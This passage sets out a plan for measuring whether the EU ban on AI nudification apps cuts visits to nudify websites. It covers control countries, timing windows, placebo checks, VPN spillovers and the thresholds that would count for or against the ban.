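The ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Most pictures of people in bikinis fall outside it, so the "minimal attire" share that AI Forensics measured on X would be the wrong outcome to track. The number of deepfakes online would also be a poor choice. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from a network of hotlines for reporting child abuse material, points out that banning the tools does not remove what is already in circulation.

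### Outcomes and controls for the ban

The best available outcome to measure is probably monthly visits from EU countries to nudification websites. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, found 181 such sites with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Similarweb, a web analytics company, estimates each site's monthly visits by country, so an analyst may still be able to get figures from before the ban.

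The plan has to fix the list of sites. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* counted 20.7 million monthly visits to 31 sites in May 2025, and Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, covered 85 sites. The later figure of 40 million does not show that use doubled from 20.7 million, because it covers a different list and counts visitors rather than visits. The main series should follow the same 181 sites throughout. A second series should add new sites found by repeating ISD's search every three months.

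Sites that were popular in 2026 will tend to lose visitors as they close or go out of fashion, with or without a ban. The plan therefore compares visits to the same sites from different places:

log(visits from the EU) − log(visits from control countries)

A site's ordinary decline affects both terms, and so does a better image model that the site offers everywhere. The United States and the United Kingdom are poor controls because both have new rules requiring platforms to remove such images within 48 hours (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, *Targeted and Ignored*, 2026). Switzerland, Canada and Japan could serve as controls if they have not introduced similar rules. EU visits to sites that make AI pornography of invented people would provide a second control, for changes within Europe.

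The ban aims to reduce use, so the outcome is visits, and the exposure measure should be the number of people online in each group of countries. Total web traffic would be misleading because it can fall while visits to smaller sites hold steady. Southern (2026), in *Visits To The Top Million Websites Fell 12%, Data Shows*, reports that the fall barely affected sites outside the top 100, which presumably include nudification sites.

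Visits are still only a stand-in for harm. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*, from a publication on digital deception, found that more and more of these services can turn one photograph into a short explicit video, so each visit may now do more damage. Two other measures come closer to the victims:

- **Repeated name searches.** Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites. They found 50 members affected, but only eight with manipulated images still online. A fall from eight to four could easily be chance, so the search should include national politicians as well.
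- **Victim surveys.** beSpacific's *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* relays a Save the Children survey in Spain in which one in five young respondents said that someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude while they were minors. A lifetime figure like this changes slowly. A survey about the past 12 months would respond faster, but detecting a fall from 5% to 4% would take about 6,700 respondents in each wave.

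The number of complaints would be a poor outcome measure. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces a dedicated complaint tool, and complaints may rise simply because people learn that the tool exists.

### Dates and other changes

Companies could see the ban coming for months. The Council of the EU's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026) dates Parliament's amendments to 26 March 2026 and its final position to 16 June. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to humanxai (2026), a website on AI and society. The plan treats these months separately.

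| Period | Use |
|---|---|
| March 2024 to February 2026 | Baseline trend |
| March to November 2026 | Anticipation window |
| December 2026 | Left out, because the ban began during the month |
| January to December 2027 | Main comparison with the last 12 months of the baseline |

Comparing two full years removes the seasonal pattern. The last baseline year includes the Grok scandal, so the analyst should repeat the comparison leaving out December 2025 to February 2026. A fall in EU visits relative to the controls during the anticipation window would suggest that some sites had prepared early.

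Other changes began on the same day. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that providers of older generative AI systems must now also mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable way. The European Commission sent requests for information about nudification apps to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. The main comparison can measure only the combined effect of these changes.

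The way visitors reach the sites may help separate the possible causes of a fall in visits. ISD found that 52.4% of visits to the ten largest sites were direct, without a search engine or advertisement. If only visits through search and advertising fall, pressure on the platforms is the more likely cause.

The plan uses each month from June 2024 to December 2025 as a placebo date, comparing the three months before it with the three months that start with it. This gives 19 placebo estimates to compare with a three-month estimate for the real date. Because the windows overlap, this is only an informal check.

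### Spillovers and uneven enforcement

Some EU visitors will use a virtual private network to appear to be elsewhere. If the EU and the control countries each start with 100 visits, EU visits might fall to 70, with ten of the missing 30 now seeming to come from the control countries. The comparison then gives 70/110, or 0.64, an apparent cut of 36%, although EU users really made only 20% fewer visits. A worldwide closure would instead reduce visits in the control countries too, hiding part of the ban's effect. The plan should therefore also include reporting total visits worldwide.

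Visitors may also move to apps or to models on their own computers. Advertising gives a partial view of the apps. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted more than 25,000 nudifier ads on Meta's platforms in 2025, though some led to services that apparently did not deliver the promised images.

Enforcement does not begin evenly across the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament are concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lack a proper enforcement framework. Comparing visits from these countries with visits from the other 24 could show the effect of national enforcement, though the three may differ from the rest in other ways. It can't show the effect of the ban itself, because the ban applies in all 27.

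According to Grüne (2026), the Austrian Green party, the 81 members also asked the Commission to enforce the ban actively instead of waiting for complaints. If the authorities can't pursue all 181 sites at once, they could still use a lottery, choosing the first 90 at random from groups of sites of similar size. If the change in log visits has a standard deviation of 0.8 between sites, comparing the two groups would detect a 28% cut in visits at a typical site four times out of five. Visitors who switch from the first group to the second would exaggerate the effect, which is another reason to track total visits.

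### The result that would count against the ban

Before looking at data from 2027, supporters and opponents should agree on the smallest reduction that would make the ban worthwhile. Suppose they choose 20%, a ratio of 0.80.

| 95% interval for the ratio | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 0.80 | The ban and the measures that began with it cut visits by more than a fifth |
| Includes 0.80 | Undecided |
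| Entirely above 0.80 | The result counts against the ban |

If the monthly log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.10 and neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.5, the interval would extend about 14% either side of the estimate. The ratio would have to be below about 0.70 to support the ban and above about 0.92 to count against it. If the true reduction were 20%, the result after one year would usually be inconclusive.

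The plan needs two further conditions. If the ratio is low but visits to newly found sites have replaced the lost visits, the result also counts against the ban. If large sites close worldwide, the ratio no longer measures the full effect, so the analyst should compare worldwide visits with visits to sites that make pornography of invented people.
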